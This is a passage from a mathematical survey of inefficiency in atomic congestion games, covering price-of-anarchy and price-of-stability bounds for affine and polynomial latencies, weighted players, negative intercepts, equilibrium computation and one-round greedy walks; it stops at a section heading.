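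The bound is again 5/2 when each player still chooses a single resource but not all players have the same options. Caragiannis and colleagues place servers at the nodes of a binary tree and let every edge be a client who may use the server at either end. Each server's latency function is 2/3 of its parent's. In the bad equilibrium, all clients choose the end nearer the root, which puts two of them on each server. A client on a server with latency function ax has a latency of 2a. At the other end, she would be the third user of a server with latency function (2/3)ax, so her latency would also be 2a. In the optimum, all clients choose the end further from the root and have a server to themselves.

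Clients at the bottom of the tree could move to empty servers, which would spoil the ratio. To prevent this, a chain of further servers hangs from each leaf. Each server in the chain has half the latency of the one before and one client in the equilibrium. As the tree grows, the ratio of the two social costs tends to 15/6, or 5/2. Differences in which servers players may choose are therefore enough to raise the price of anarchy to 5/2, even without long routes or overlapping sets. If all the servers are identical, the bound drops to about 2.012.

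### Players of different sizes

Some players use more of a resource than others, as when one Internet provider sends far more traffic than its neighbour. A weighted game models this by giving each player i a weight wᵢ. The load on a resource is the total weight of its users, and the social cost is the sum of the players' delays, each multiplied by the player's weight. Weighted games with affine latencies always have a pure Nash equilibrium, though weighted games in general may not.

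Awerbuch and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy of weighted affine games is exactly (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. A player who switches now adds wᵢ to a load instead of 1. Multiply her equilibrium inequality by wᵢ and add up over all players:

C(s) ≤ Σₑ aₑyₑzₑ + Σₑ aₑ · (sum of wᵢ² over the players who use e in o) + Σₑ bₑyₑ.

The squares of positive weights add up to at most the square of their sum, which is yₑ². The last two terms are therefore at most C(o). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the first term by √(C(s) · C(o)). Dividing by C(o) and writing r for the square root of C(s)/C(o) gives

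r² ≤ r + 1.

The largest r that satisfies this is the golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, so C(s)/C(o) is at most φ² = φ + 1 ≈ 2.618. ∎

The network with three junctions shows that the bound of 2.618 for weighted drivers is exact. If drivers 1 and 2 have weight φ and drivers 3 and 4 have weight 1, each of the four slow roads carries φ times its optimal load when everybody takes the detour, and every driver is still indifferent. When all drivers have equal weight, loads have to be whole numbers, so the roads can carry one or two times their optimal load but nothing in between, such as φ. This restriction lowers the bound from 2.618 to 2.5.

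Restricting the network to parallel links lowers the worst-case price of anarchy for equal players, but not for players with different weights. Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden prove in *Weighted Congestion Games* that the price of anarchy on parallel links can be arbitrarily close to 2.618, even when every player may use every link. The shape of the network therefore makes no difference to the worst case when players are unequal, just as it makes none when they are negligible.

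### Two players, and players with the same options

With only two players, the price of anarchy is exactly 2. The upper bound holds because no load can exceed 2. If player i switched to oᵢ, her delay on each resource e in oᵢ would be at most 2aₑ + bₑ, and her delay on it in the optimum is at least aₑ + bₑ. Her total delay at equilibrium is therefore at most twice her total delay in the optimum.

In a matching example, each of two drivers has her own road with latency x and a detour that consists of the other driver's road and a side road with constant latency 1. If both take their own roads, each has latency 1. If both take detours, each has latency 1 + 1 = 2, and neither gains by switching back, because she would share her own road with the other driver and still have latency 2. A third player allows a worse equilibrium because a driver who considers switching can then find two others on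 her road instead of one.

Players also do better when they all have the same list of choices. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that in such symmetric games with n players the price of anarchy is exactly

(5n − 2)/(2n + 1).

For symmetric games, the bound is 8/5 for two players, 13/7 for three and about 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as n grows. All players in a symmetric game have the same strategies available, so at equilibrium no player can lower her cost by switching to any player's optimal strategy. We can therefore compare her cost with the average cost of switching to each of the n optimal strategies. Some of these strategies include resources she already uses, where switching would add no load. The general proof counts an extra unit of load on every resource in the strategy she switches to, so accounting for the overlap gives a smaller bound.

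To see how much, let all latencies be x. Averaging over the n optimal choices and adding up over the players gives

C(s) ≤ Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + 1) − (1/n) Σₑ yₑzₑ = ((n − 1)/n) Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + 1) + (1/n) Σₑ yₑ.

The separating inequality bounds the first sum on the right, and the second is at most C(o). Collecting terms,

((2n + 1)/(3n)) · C(s) ≤ ((5n − 2)/(3n)) · C(o),

which is the bound. The correction has weight 1/n, so it fades as the number of players rises.

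The symmetric game that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias built to match this bound was not a road network, and they asked whether routing games with a single origin and destination could be as bad. More than a decade later, Correa, de Jong and colleagues showed in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* that they can. Their network has n parallel paths of 2n − 1 roads each. The first and last road of each path have latency 2x and the others have latency x. At the optimum, each driver has a path to herself and a total latency of 2 + (2n − 3) + 2 = 2n + 1.

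Free links let a driver who has reached the end of an even-numbered road go back to the start of the corresponding road on a neighbouring path. In the bad equilibrium, every driver zigzags across the network and drives each even-numbered road twice, on two different paths. Each path has n − 1 such roads, and each of them carries two drivers. A driver's total travel time is therefore 5n − 2, made up of 2 × 2 × (n − 1) on the even-numbered roads, n − 2 on the odd-numbered ones in the middle and 4 at the two ends. No other route is faster for her, given the routes the others take.

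### When the longest delay matters

A bound on total delay still allows one player to be delayed much longer than the rest. Suppose the social cost is instead the longest delay of any player, and the optimum is the outcome that minimizes it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that the price of anarchy then grows in proportion to √n in asymmetric games with n players.

Their example is a route with k stages. One driver travels the whole route, and each stage also has k − 1 local drivers who travel only that stage. Each stage offers one short road with latency x and k − 1 separate long paths, each made up of k roads with latency x. If each local driver takes a different long path, the through driver has the short roads to herself, and every driver's total delay is k. If everybody uses the short roads, each of them carries k drivers. A local driver's delay is still k, and it would also be k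 on a long path, so she gains nothing by switching. The through driver's delay is k at each of the k stages, or k² in total, and she cannot reduce it by taking long paths. The longest delay has risen from k to k², with n = k² − k + 1 players. For k = 10, the game has 91 players and the ratio is 10.

The same equilibrium is far less inefficient when measured by total delay. Total delay is lowest when half the drivers at each stage stay on the short road, and for even k this minimum is three quarters of the equilibrium total. The price of anarchy by that measure is therefore 4/3, even though the through driver waits ten times as long as she needs to.

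The 5/2 theorem also implies that, in asymmetric affine games, the longest delay in an equilibrium is at most order √n times the longest delay at the optimum. Let M be the longest delay at the optimum, let player 1 have the longest delay in the equilibrium, and again take all latencies to be x. Her strategy o₁ in the optimum uses at most M resources, and switching to it would add at most 1 to the load on each. Since switching can't reduce her delay, her delay is at most M plus the sum of the equilibrium loads zₑ over the resources in o₁. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of that sum is at most M · C(s), and the theorem bounds C(s) by 5/2 times the total delay at the optimum, which is at most nM. Her delay is therefore at most (1 + √(5n/2)) · M.

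In symmetric games, the longest delay is at most 5/2 times its optimum for any n. The worst-off player could switch to any other player's optimal choice, so her delay cannot rise far above the average. The through driver's long delay depends on nobody else making the same trip.

### How good is the best equilibrium?

As the comparison of potential and social cost showed, the price of stability of affine games is at most 2, a bound that Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues derive from a general rule for games in which the two stay within constant factors of each other. Writing the potential in a slightly different way leads to a better bound. With affine latencies,

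Φ(s) = ½C(s) + ½ Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ) · xₑ(s).

Let m again be the equilibrium with the smallest potential, and let zₑ now be its loads. Since Φ(m) ≤ Φ(o),

C(m) + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)zₑ ≤ C(o) + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)yₑ.

This inequality uses only that m has no higher potential than the optimum. But m is also an equilibrium, so it satisfies the inequality from the 5/2 proof:

C(m) ≤ Σₑ aₑyₑzₑ + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)yₑ.

Neither inequality alone gives a bound better than 2, but adding t times the potential inequality to (1 − t) times the equilibrium inequality does.

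| Weight t on the potential inequality | Bound on C(m)/C(o) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/2 |
| 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.464 | 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577 |
| 1/2 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 2 |

In *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) gave the two inequalities equal weight and obtained an upper bound of 8/5 on the price of stability. They also found games whose price of stability approaches 1 + 1/√3, about 0.02 lower. Caragiannis and colleagues closed the gap a year later by letting the weights differ.

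With t = 2√3 − 3, the calculation is short. For all non-negative whole numbers y and z,

y + (1 − t)yz − tz ≤ y² + (1 − 2t)z².

This value of t makes (1 − t)² equal to 4(1 − 2t), so the right side minus the left is (y − cz)² − y + tz, with c = (1 − t)/2 ≈ 0.268. Writing d for y − cz turns the difference into d² − d + (t − c)z. Since d² − d is never below −1/4 and t − c is about 0.196, the difference is positive once z is at least 2. For z = 0 it is y² − y, and for z = 1 it is zero at y = 1 and positive at every other whole number. Applying the inequality to each resource in the mixture gives

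C(m) ≤ (1 + t)C(o) + (1 − 2t)C(m),

so C(m)/C(o) is at most (1 + t)/(2t) = 1 + 1/√3. ∎

In the games that approach this ratio, the players' worse choices are dominant, meaning that each player does at least as well with them whatever the others do. A small change to the latencies makes these choices strictly dominant, so the bad outcome is the only equilibrium and a planner who can only propose outcomes cannot prevent it. The construction has a resource for every group of about 21% of the players. Members of the group use the resource if they make the better choice, and everyone else uses it if they make the worse one, so a player who makes the worse choice mostly burdens others.

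The price of stability is lower in some simpler games. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is 4/3 if each player uses a single resource, by starting at the optimum and letting dissatisfied players on the slowest resources move first. Anshelevich and colleagues prove the same bound for routing games in which all players start from one source, even if their destinations differ. For the longest delay, however, even the price of stability can grow in proportion to √n, because a small change to the game with the through driver makes the crowded short roads the only equilibrium.

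## What do the guarantees owe to affine latency functions?

Affine latencies grow slowly enough for the price of anarchy to have a constant bound, and they make the social cost quadratic, so the exact bounds of 4/3 and 5/2 are easy to find. Polynomial latencies of a fixed degree also have constant bounds, but with finitely many players these bounds rise very quickly with the degree. If latencies can grow faster than every polynomial, or if the intercept b can be negative, there is no constant bound.

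### Slow growth and quadratic costs

An affine latency ax + b with a, b ≥ 0 at most doubles when the load x doubles, because 2ax + b ≤ 2(ax + b). Adding one user to a resource already in use therefore at most doubles its delay, since x + 1 ≤ 2x when x ≥ 1.

A growth limit of this kind gives atomic games a constant bound even if latencies are not affine. Suppose latencies never decrease as load grows, and doubling the load multiplies the delay by at most a whole number K. As in the 5/2 proof, let z be a resource's load in equilibrium and y its load in the optimum. We need to bound y · ℓ(z + 1), the total delay that the y players who use the resource in the optimum would expect if each considered switching to it alone.

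- If z ≥ 2Ky, then ℓ(z + 1) ≤ Kℓ(z), so y · ℓ(z + 1) is at most half of z · ℓ(z).
- If z < 2Ky, then z + 1 is at most 2Ky. A fixed number of doublings takes y to that load or beyond, so ℓ(z + 1) ≤ λℓ(y), where λ depends only on K.

Summing over the resources gives C(s) ≤ λC(o) + ½C(s), so C(s) ≤ 2λC(o). For K = 2, λ is 4 and the bound is 8.

The bound falls from 8 to 5/2 because the social cost is quadratic. The only term that involves both outcomes is a product of their loads, so the separating inequality from the 5/2 proof holds for every resource, whatever its coefficients a and b.

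### Reducing every latency to x

Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik (2011), in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics*, show that any affine game can be rebuilt as a game in which every latency is x. If the coefficients are whole numbers, each resource e with latency aₑx + bₑ is replaced by aₑ shared resources, which all users of e take, and bₑ private resources for each player, which only she takes when she uses e. When e has x users, each of them has a delay of x on every shared resource and 1 on every private one, so her total is still aₑx + bₑ. Multiplying all delays by a common factor turns fractional coefficients into whole numbers and leaves the price of anarchy unchanged.

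In the game with a narrow road of latency x and a wide road of constant latency 2, the narrow road stays as it is and the wide road becomes two private resources for each driver. Each driver has the same delay in every outcome as in the original game, so best responses and equilibria are also the same.

The reduction shows that players in affine games affect one another only in pairs. When every latency is x, a player's delay is the number of resources she uses plus, for each other player, the number of resources the two share. The delay that one player causes another does not depend on what anyone else does. With latency x², the second user of a resource adds 3 to the first user's delay and the third adds 5, so no combination of resources with latency x can reproduce these delays.

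The reduction can turn a symmetric game into an asymmetric one, because each player has different private resources, and the new game may not be played on a road network. Bounds for symmetric games or particular networks therefore need separate proofs. The reduction also requires bₑ ≥ 0, since a player cannot have a negative number of private resources.

### Polynomials with negligible players

Suppose latencies are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients. In a nonatomic game, a road with such a latency is equivalent to a chain of roads, one for each term of the polynomial. Roughgarden's theorem on network topology then implies that the worst case is a Pigou network whose narrow road has latency xᵈ.

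The equilibrium still costs 1, and the optimum leaves x = 1/(d + 1)^{1/d} of the traffic on the narrow road, the point at which one more driver would add as much delay as on the wide road. The price of anarchy is therefore

1 / (1 − d/(d + 1)^{1 + 1/d}).

The price of anarchy is 4/3 for d = 1, about 1.626 for d = 2 and about 1.896 for d = 3. For large d, the optimal routing sends a share of roughly (ln d)/d of the drivers to the wide road, and the remaining drivers' total delay is less than 1/(d + 1). The optimal total delay is then close to (ln d)/d, so the price of anarchy grows like d/ln d.

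### Polynomials with finitely many players

The atomic bound grows much faster, as a game with three players and three resources shows. Each player can use either her own resource or both of the others. If each player uses her own, each has a delay of 1. If each player uses the other two, every resource has two users.

| Latency | Delay if everyone uses the other two | Delay after switching alone | Equilibrium? |
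|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | No |
| x² | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 | Yes |
| x³ | 8 + 8 = 16 | 27 | Yes |

With latency x², every player can be stuck at eight times the optimal delay. Each has a delay of 4 + 4 = 8, and returning to her own resource, which two others are using, would raise its delay from 4 to 9. A driver too small to affect the delay would face only 4 and would switch. Replacing each player with just two would also break the equilibrium, because each resource would then have four users and a player could cut her delay from 16 + 16 = 32 to 25 by switching.

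With steeper latencies, an equilibrium can have more players on the wrong resources. Suppose each of q + 1 players chooses between her own resource and all q others. If everyone uses the others, each resource has q users and latency qᵈ, so each player's delay is q · qᵈ = qᵈ⁺¹. A player who switched alone would have a delay of (q + 1)ᵈ, so the outcome is an equilibrium if qᵈ⁺¹ ≤ (q + 1)ᵈ. Its social cost is qᵈ⁺¹ times the optimum.

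Let ρ be the positive number at which the two sides are equal, ρᵈ⁺¹ = (ρ + 1)ᵈ. For d = 1, ρ is the golden ratio. Aland and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is exactly ρᵈ⁺¹ when players may have different weights. For equal players, loads must be whole numbers, and the exact value is slightly lower. If k is ρ rounded down, it equals

[(k + 1)²ᵈ⁺¹ − kᵈ⁺¹(k + 2)ᵈ] / [(k + 1)ᵈ⁺¹ − kᵈ⁺¹ − (k + 2)ᵈ + (k + 1)ᵈ].

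The formula comes from the same calculation as 5/2. The separating inequality becomes y(z + 1)ᵈ ≤ λyᵈ⁺¹ + μzᵈ⁺¹, with equality when a resource has one player in the optimum and k or k + 1 in the equilibrium. For d = 2, k is 2, so the equalities are 9 = λ + 8μ and 16 = λ + 27μ. They give λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, so λ/(1 − μ) is 115/12.

| Degree | Negligible players | Equal players | Players with different weights |
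|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 1.626 | 9.583 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 1.896 | 41.54 | 47.82 |
| 4 | 2.151 | 267.6 | 277.0 |

Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2019) note in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* that ρ itself grows like d/ln d, the same rate as the nonatomic price of anarchy. In atomic games, however, a resource in equilibrium can carry ρ times its optimal load, and the social cost raises that load to the power d + 1.

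When players have equal weights, the best equilibrium can have a far lower social cost than the worst. The sum 1ᵈ + 2ᵈ + … + xᵈ is at least xᵈ⁺¹/(d + 1), so the social cost is at most d + 1 times the potential. The argument that bounded the price of stability by 2 for affine latencies therefore gives a bound of d + 1. For cubic latencies, the social cost of the best equilibrium is at most 4 times the optimum, while that of the worst can be 41.5 times the optimum. The best equilibrium largely loses this advantage when players have different weights. Christodoulou and colleagues construct games in which the ratio of its social cost to the optimum grows exponentially with d, nearly matching the general upper bound.

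Giving all players the same choices does not reduce inefficiency much either. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that, as the number of players grows, symmetric games become as inefficient as asymmetric ones, for general latencies as well as affine ones. Hao and Michini (2023), in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, find that this is nearly true of road networks with polynomial latencies. For symmetric games on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, they obtain an upper bound of 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, where d is the degree of the polynomial. This is much lower than the general bound for cubic latencies (15 instead of 41.5), but for affine latencies it is 3, which is weaker than the general bound of 5/2.

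### Latencies with no constant bound

If the degree can be arbitrarily large, so can the bounds in the table, even on Pigou's two roads. The bounds can also be arbitrarily large for the queueing latency 1/(u − x), which becomes infinitely steep as traffic x approaches the capacity u.

Spare capacity restores a bound for queues when each player is negligibly small. If a fraction β of every link's capacity is unused at equilibrium, total delay is at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times the optimum. Roughgarden (2009) concludes that 10% spare capacity is enough for near-optimal routing, but "near-optimal" is generous because the bound at 10% is about 2.08. At 25%, the bound is 1.5.

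In atomic games, a single latency function can rule out a constant bound on the price of anarchy. The three-resource example shows this when every latency is 2ˣ and k players replace each original player. If everyone uses their own resource, each player's delay is 2ᵏ. If everyone uses the other two, each resource has 2k users and each player's delay is 2 · 2²ᵏ = 2²ᵏ⁺¹. A player who switched alone would be user number 2k + 1 of her own resource and have the same delay, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium costs 2ᵏ⁺¹ times the optimum, or 2,048 times with 30 players.

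Here one more user never more than doubles the delay, just as with affine latencies. But that limit alone is not enough, because doubling the load from x to 2x multiplies the delay by 2ˣ, which grows without bound. Any latency that satisfies the growth limit for some fixed K has a delay at load x of at most a constant times a power of x.

Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games*, prove that the ratio can grow without limit for a large family of latencies that outgrow every polynomial. The example with 2ˣ is an instance of their construction, in which the number of players grows while the resources stay the same. Their result also covers functions that rise much more slowly, such as x^{ln x}. When a resource with this latency is heavily loaded, one more user raises its delay by only a small fraction, but doubling the load multiplies the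 delay by a factor that grows with the load. For polynomials, and for polynomials multiplied by powers of log x, they find that the price of anarchy is bounded regardless of the number of players.

### Negative intercepts

An affine latency with a negative intercept can still give a positive delay at every load that occurs in an atomic game. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it needs a second to reset. They model its delay for x tasks as 2x − 1. The intercept is −1, but the delay is positive whenever the machine is in use, because x is then at least 1.

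To prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded with such intercepts, Piliouras and colleagues use a game with two players and four resources. Each player chooses between A and B. Each choice consists of two resources, and the players always share exactly one. The following numbers fit their construction.

| Resource | Who can use it | Delay for one user | Delay for two users | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
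| AA | Player 1 with A, player 2 with A | 0.1 | 100.9 | 100.8x − 100.7 |
| AB | Player 1 with A, player 2 with B | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.8x − 99.7 |
| BA | Player 1 with B, player 2 with A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8x − 0.7 |
| BB | Player 1 with B, player 2 with B | 0.1 | 100.9 | 100.8x − 100.7 |

If player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A, they share BA and each has one other resource to herself. Each player's delay is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, they share AB and each player's delay is 99.9 + 0.1 = 100. If either player then switched alone, they would share AA or BB and her delay would rise to 101. The second outcome is therefore a strict equilibrium, with delays 100 times those of the optimum. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the ratio as high as we like.

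The bound of 2 for two-player games fails here because a second user raises the delay on AB from 0.1 to 99.9 instead of at most doubling it.

Limiting the slopes of the latency functions does not restore a bound on the price of anarchy if players can randomise. Piliouras and colleagues consider two players and two identical resources, each with delay ε² for one user and ε for two, where ε is small. The optimum puts one player on each resource. If both players choose by tossing a coin, neither can lower their expected delay by choosing one resource with certainty, and the expected social cost is (1 + ε)/(2ε) times the optimum. With ε = 0.01, a second user adds less than 0.01 to the delay, but the ratio is 50.5.

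Piliouras and colleagues regard the condition b ≥ 0 as an algebraic convention that doesn't affect how players behave. They point out that curves fitted to real delays often have negative coefficients, and that a polynomial of degree d must satisfy d + 1 sign conditions before the classical bounds apply. Adding a fixed delay also changes the ratio but not the players' incentives, as with the ten-minute bridge. In the four-resource game, adding 100.7 to every latency makes all the intercepts non-negative. This change adds 201.4 to the delay of every choice and lowers the ratio from 100 to 301.4/202.4, or about 1.49.

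The condition b ≥ 0 is arguably more than a convention, because anyone can test it by measuring delays. For an affine latency, it holds exactly when two users have at most twice the delay of one. A negative intercept violates this bound, and the four-resource game is so inefficient because the violation is huge. If the delays are true waiting times, the players wait 100 times as long as necessary, and a theorem guaranteeing a small constant here would be false.

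A mildly negative intercept does much less damage. If every latency is a multiple of 2x − 1, doubling the load at most triples the delay, so a constant bound exists. The inequality

y(2z + 1) ≤ (13/5) · y(2y − 1) + (2/5) · z(2z − 1)

holds for all non-negative whole numbers y and z and gives a bound of 13/3, or about 4.33. The three-player game that reaches 5/2 for affine latencies also reaches this bound if each h has latency 4x − 2 and each g has latency 2x − 1. In the bad equilibrium each player's delay is 13, it would still be 13 if she switched alone, and at the optimum it is 3.

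For latencies fitted to data, the sign of the intercept therefore matters less than how quickly the delay rises over the loads that occur. Forcing the intercept to be non-negative would make the 5/2 theorem apply to the fitted curve, but not necessarily to the system. At higher degrees, the signs of the coefficients are an even poorer guide. The latency x² − x + 1 has a negative coefficient, yet its delay rises less than 4.5-fold when the load doubles. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, avoid the coefficients by describing each latency by its values at loads 1 to n. They then compute the exact price of anarchy with a linear program, which also produces a worst-case game. However, if the delay for a single user is close to zero, a small measurement error can greatly change the growth factor and therefore the guarantee.

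### Why affine games became the standard test class

Affine games are the simplest games in which congestion matters, and their constants are small enough to be informative. A guarantee of 5/2 rules out most of the harm one might fear from selfish play, while the guarantee of 267.6 for degree 4 rules out very little. The proofs are also short, and a three-player game is enough to show that 5/2 is exact. Affine games are therefore convenient for teaching, and Sakos uses them to introduce both the nonatomic and the atomic model.

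Because the constants are exact, researchers can isolate the effect of changing another part of the model. For example, the rise from 2.5 to 2.618 when players have different weights is due entirely to the weights. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) gives the exact bound for two players as a function of their weights. Some of the worst cases occur when the weights differ only slightly, which looser bounds could easily hide.

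Bhawalkar and colleagues give a more general method for finding the best λ and μ in weighted games with almost any class of latencies, and they prove that the resulting bound is exact. Their method involves a separate condition for every latency function and every pair of loads. For affine latencies and equal players, however, only two pairs of loads determine the answer, and both can be checked by hand.

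## How good is greedy play before an equilibrium is reached?

Suppose players in a game with affine latencies arrive one at a time, and each makes a best response to those already there. Once everyone has chosen, the total delay is at most 2 + √5, or about 4.24, times the optimum. This is worse than the equilibrium bound of 5/2, but it takes only one move per player, whereas reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially many. If players start from a bad outcome instead of an empty network, the guarantee after one round is much weaker. It improves quickly with further rounds, provided that no player gets far more turns than the others.

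### Why players may not reach an equilibrium

Rosenthal's potential falls with every improving move, so an equilibrium is an outcome whose potential no single player's move can lower. Finding such an outcome is a local search problem. A local search problem is in the class PLS (polynomial local search) if a computer can quickly produce a starting solution, evaluate any solution, and either find a small change that improves it or confirm that none exists. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. Most researchers consider such an algorithm unlikely to exist.

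Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, gave a simpler proof for road networks and showed that affine latencies do not make the problem easier. The proofs also yield games with starting outcomes from which best responses take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, whatever order the players move in.

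Such long sequences need latencies of very different sizes. Suppose there are n players and m resources, and the coefficients aₑ and bₑ are whole numbers of at most A. The potential is then a whole number of at most 2mAn², and each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so play stops within 2mAn² moves. An exponentially long sequence therefore requires exponentially large coefficients, and most of its moves lower the potential by a tiny fraction.

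Players also reach an equilibrium quickly when each uses a single resource, whatever the latencies. There are at most nm different delays, one for each resource and load. We can replace each delay by its rank, from smallest to largest. A player who moves to a resource with a lower delay also moves to a lower rank, so the potential computed from the ranks falls by at least 1. This potential starts at no more than n · nm, so the players reach an equilibrium within n²m moves.

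Ackermann and colleagues extend this argument to games in which each player picks any k resources from a list, or a spanning tree of a network. The argument fails for routes because a driver can swap one road for two others, which may lower her total delay but raise the sum of the ranks. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) lists as an open problem how long play can take when every choice contains only a few resources.

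Greedy play can be slow to reach an equilibrium even when one is easy to compute. If all drivers share one origin and one destination, a standard network-flow algorithm finds an equilibrium efficiently. But Ackermann and colleagues construct starting outcomes in such networks from which all best-response sequences to an equilibrium are exponentially long.

Aiming for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut her delay by more than a fixed factor, does not remove the difficulty in general. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that this problem is also PLS-complete for arbitrary latencies. For affine latencies, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, efficiently find outcomes in which no player can cut her delay by a factor much above 2. Their algorithm uses a fairly short sequence of best responses,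 but it has to choose who moves when. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* shows that random noise helps too: if every delay receives an independent random perturbation, improving moves lead to an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time on average. (*A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) allows any fixed degree of approximation.)

### One round from an empty start

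In *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games*, Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos proved the bound of 2 + √5 for a one-round walk that starts with no player on any resource. The version below follows Bilò's *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (2011). We can take every latency to be x because the reduction in the previous section preserves best responses.

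Let s be the final outcome and o the optimum, with loads zₑ and yₑ on resource e. The players' costs on arrival add up to the potential,

Φ(s) = Σₑ zₑ(zₑ + 1)/2.

On arrival, player i could have made her optimal choice oᵢ instead. No resource in oᵢ had more than zₑ users at that time, so her delay would have been at most the sum of zₑ + 1 over the resources in oᵢ. Her actual choice cost no more than that. Adding up over all players gives

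Σₑ zₑ(zₑ + 1)/2 ≤ Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + 1).

The right side is the same as in the 5/2 proof, but the left side is now the potential instead of C(s), and the potential can be little more than half of C(s). A greedy player's choice was the best available when she arrived, but later arrivals may since have doubled her delay.

To finish the proof, we need the inequality

z² − (2 + √5)y² ≤ (1 + √5) · [z(z + 1)/2 − y(z + 1)]

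for all non-negative whole numbers y and z. Summed over the resources, the square brackets add up to at most zero, so C(s) ≤ (2 + √5)C(o).

To check the inequality, let φ be the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. The right side minus the left equals

(z − φ²y)²/φ + φ(z − 2y),

which cannot be negative if z ≥ 2y. Otherwise, u = 2y − z is a whole number of at least 1, and y is at least 1 too. Multiplying the difference by φ turns it into (u + y/φ)² − φ²u. This is at least (u + 1/φ)² − φ²u, which factorises as (u − 1)(u − 1/φ²) and is never negative. ∎

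The two sides are equal when y = z = 1, and nearly equal relative to the costs when both loads are large and z is about 2.618 times y. In *Performance of One-Round Walks in Linear Congestion Games*, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) used these two kinds of resource to build games whose ratios approach 2 + √5, so the bound is exact. The best previous lower bound was 4. In *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games*, Bilò and Vinci (2022) showed that the bound is exact even if each player uses only one resource. They also point out that a one-round walk is a greedy online algorithm, which assigns each request as it arrives and never revises the assignment.

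### A line of resources

A simple game shows how greedy play can be worse than any equilibrium. The resources are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has latency x. Player i can use either resource i alone or resources i + 1 and i + 2 together. Before these players arrive in order, two extra players arrive who have no choice. One must use resource 1, and the other must use resources 1 and 2.

When player i arrives, resource i has two users, resource i + 1 has one and resource i + 2 has none. Her delay would be 3 on resource i and 2 + 1 = 3 on the other two combined. If she breaks the tie by taking the pair, player i + 1 faces the same situation with every resource number one higher.

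At the end, almost every resource has two users and contributes 4 to the total delay. If each player had used her own resource, almost every resource would have had one user and contributed 1. With 100 players after the two extra ones, the total is 405 instead of 111, and the ratio tends to 4 as the line grows. The ties aren't essential, since every player would strictly prefer the pair if each resource were slightly faster than the one before.

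A typical player's delay is 3 when she arrives and rises to 4 when the next player joins her on resource i + 2. She could lower it back to 3 by returning to resource i, so the outcome is not an equilibrium and the 5/2 bound does not apply.

Concern for others would not prevent this. Suppose each player minimises the increase in everybody's total delay. Joining resource i would raise its contribution from 4 to 9, an increase of 5, while taking the pair would add 3 + 1 = 4, so she would strictly prefer the pair. She considers the players already present but not those still to come. For games where each player uses one resource, Bilò and Vinci report that one round of this cooperative play has an exact worst-case ratio of 17/3, or about 5.67, compared with 4.24 for selfish play.

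### Other players and steeper latencies

If players have different weights, we can multiply each player's arrival inequality by her weight before adding up. On a resource with latency ax + b, the load-dependent part of the left side is then at least ½az², and that of the right side is at most a(yz + y²). Let r be the square root of C(s)/C(o). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

r²/2 ≤ r + 1.

The largest solution is r = 1 + √3, so the ratio is at most 4 + 2√3, or about 7.46. Christodoulou and colleagues proved this bound as well, and Bilò and Vinci showed that it is exact. The corresponding inequality for equilibria was r² ≤ r + 1.

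A negligible player adds nothing to the load she joins, so the 1 on the right disappears. The inequality becomes r²/2 ≤ r, so the ratio is at most 4. *Non-Atomic One-Round Walks in Polynomial Congestion Games* (Vinci, 2016) proves that the worst-case ratio for polynomial latencies of degree p is exactly (p + 1)ᵖ⁺¹. The worst-case game is a line like the one above, with longer stretches of resources and a stream of negligible players. For equal players, Bilò gives upper bounds for quadratic and cubic latencies.

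| Players | Latencies | Worst equilibrium | One round from an empty start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Affine | 1.333 | 4 |
| Negligible | Quadratic | 1.626 | 27 |
| Negligible | Cubic | 1.896 | 256 |
| Equal | Affine | 2.5 | 4.236 |
| Equal | Quadratic | 9.583 | At most 37.59 |
| Equal | Cubic | 41.54 | At most 527.3 |
| Different weights | Affine | 2.618 | 7.464 |

The affine bound for negligible players is three times as large after a single round as at equilibrium, while the bound for equal players is only about 70% larger. Drivers who arrive one after another and cannot revise their routes may therefore be far less efficient than the 4/3 theorem suggests, even though each driver is negligible.

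The longest delay can also exceed its optimum by a larger factor than the total delay does. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues show that after one round from an empty start, the longest delay can be of order n^{3/4} times its optimum, compared with √n at equilibrium.

### A bad starting point

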